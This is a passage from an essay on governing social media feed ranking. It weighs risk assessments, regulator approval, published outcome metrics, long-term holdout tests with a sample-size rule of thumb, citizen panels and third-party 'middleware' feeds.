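Facebook could have taken the third step when it began to rank news by predicted likes and comments. It had the survey tools, and a few thousand quiz answers would have shown whether popular news posts left readers better informed. The fourth step might have been even more useful, because it would have drawn attention to the fact that no advertiser would notice if the clicks were worthless.

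Deciding what triggers an assessment is difficult because large platforms train too many models to assess each one. A workable rule would require an assessment only for a new type of content, a new principal or a new main metric. Companies would then have a reason to describe every change as small, and could easily do so because they write the descriptions. TikTok's risk report shows that a company assessing itself can also choose evidence that doesn't bear on the risk.

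Giving the decision to a regulator would create a different danger. *EU Kids Act draft sets 15 as age for unsupervised social media* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a leaked draft of the KIDS Act would have made very large platforms wait up to 30 days for the Commission to clear new features. LaCasse reports that the published proposal has an independent auditor examine new products and services, after which the Commission can order corrections. Such control may be acceptable for children's accounts. But requiring official permission to change a news ranking would resemble requiring a licence to edit a newspaper, and a government could delay a change it disliked until after an election. Requiring companies to publish the assessment and have an auditor check it, without needing permission, would avoid most of that danger, although a company could then go ahead despite a bad result.

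### Proposals that need no control over content

Platforms could adopt several other measures voluntarily, or under laws that don't touch the ranking itself.

Platforms could publish regular figures on outcomes, such as the share of users who regret their last session or the share of "not interested" requests that still hold a month later. X has published its ranking weights, but outsiders can learn little about results from them, and people who post can see exactly what to imitate. Outcome figures would be harder to game, because a publisher can add a question to a post to attract replies but can't easily change how a random sample of users answers a survey. The company could still choose flattering measures, so someone else should select them. American law may limit how far a state can compel publication. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that required platforms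 to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech, though figures on users' satisfaction don't involve such contested definitions.

Long-term holdout tests could show what a feed does over a year instead of a fortnight. TikTok's test is a warning about how to run them, though it needn't have been so large. For a test with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the usual rule of thumb is:

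people needed in each group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here *p* is how common the outcome is and *d* is the change to be detected. Detecting a fall from 10% to 9.5% in the share of users who report poor sleep takes about 58,000 people in each group, a tiny fraction of TikTok's 15 million. Rare harms require much larger groups, with about 1.6 million people in each to detect a fall from 0.1% to 0.09%. A company could reduce the ethical problem by recruiting only adult volunteers and ending the test once a safety feature appears to work. It could also withhold features meant to increase engagement, since going without them is less likely to harm anyone.

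Citizen panels could make value judgements that experiments can't settle. A random sample of users would hear evidence and then decide, for instance, how much viewing time a feed should give up to reduce hostility. Meta tried something similar in 2022, when it worked with Stanford University on a forum in which about 6,000 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality. Random selection makes it hard for a faction to capture a panel, and neither the state nor the company makes the judgement. But the company usually chooses the question and may ignore the answer. A majority may also vote for a feed that serves a minority badly, which is serious when the feed carries news in several languages or about several religions.

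Third-party ranking would remove the need to agree on one objective for every feed. In 2020, a Stanford group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed that independent companies, which it called "middleware", should rank or label what people see on large platforms. A user might choose a feed from a newspaper, a church or a university. Bluesky already lets people build and share feeds. Third-party ranking is the proposal least open to charges of censorship and state control. It also makes gaming harder, since a post written to suit one formula may do badly under another.

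Daphne Keller, a legal scholar who broadly supports middleware, has identified practical obstacles. To rank posts from a user's friends, a middleware company may need to read posts that those friends never agreed to share with it. Somebody also has to pay for the ranking and for moderators who know many languages. If the company earns money from advertising, it has the same reason to maximise engagement as the platform. Some users would choose a feed that shows only their own political side, as the simulated feed based on Twitter users' stated preferences suggests. Most people would probably still see the platform's own feed, because it is the default.
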